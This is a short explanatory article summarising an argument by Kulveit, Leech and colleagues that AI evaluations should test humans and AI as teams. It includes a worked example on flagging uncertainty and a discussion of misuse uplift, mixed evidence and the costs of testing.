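Most AI systems work with people. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should test the two as a team. They worry that tests in which AI competes with people encourage developers to build replacements for workers. They also argue that such tests overlook useful abilities, such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty.

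The AI system that performs best on its own may not make the best partner. Suppose one system answers 90 of 100 cases correctly but never indicates doubt, and its user has no time to check everything. Another answers only 85 correctly but marks 20 cases as uncertain, including 12 of its 15 mistakes. If the user reviews those 20 and gets 15 right, the team gets 92 right, including 77 of the 80 unmarked cases. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which improving an AI system's own accuracy made the team worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

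Tests for misuse also need to measure how much more harm a person could do with the AI system than without it. If novices complete a dangerous procedure 5 percent of the time alone and 30 percent of the time with the system's help, the system is a serious risk even if it can't carry out the procedure itself.

The evidence on human-AI teamwork is mixed. In one study that Kulveit and colleagues cite, people and AI together judged the quality of published research reviews with 89 to 96 percent accuracy, better than either alone. Another study found that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust.

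Team tests are also slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues would still test AI systems alone for quick screening, use simulated people during development and recruit real participants before release. Simulated people probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, so a good result with them doesn't show that a real team would do well. Tests with real participants have the same problem as human baselines, because the result depends on who takes part. A team of experienced doctors and AI may do far better than a team of students using the same system.
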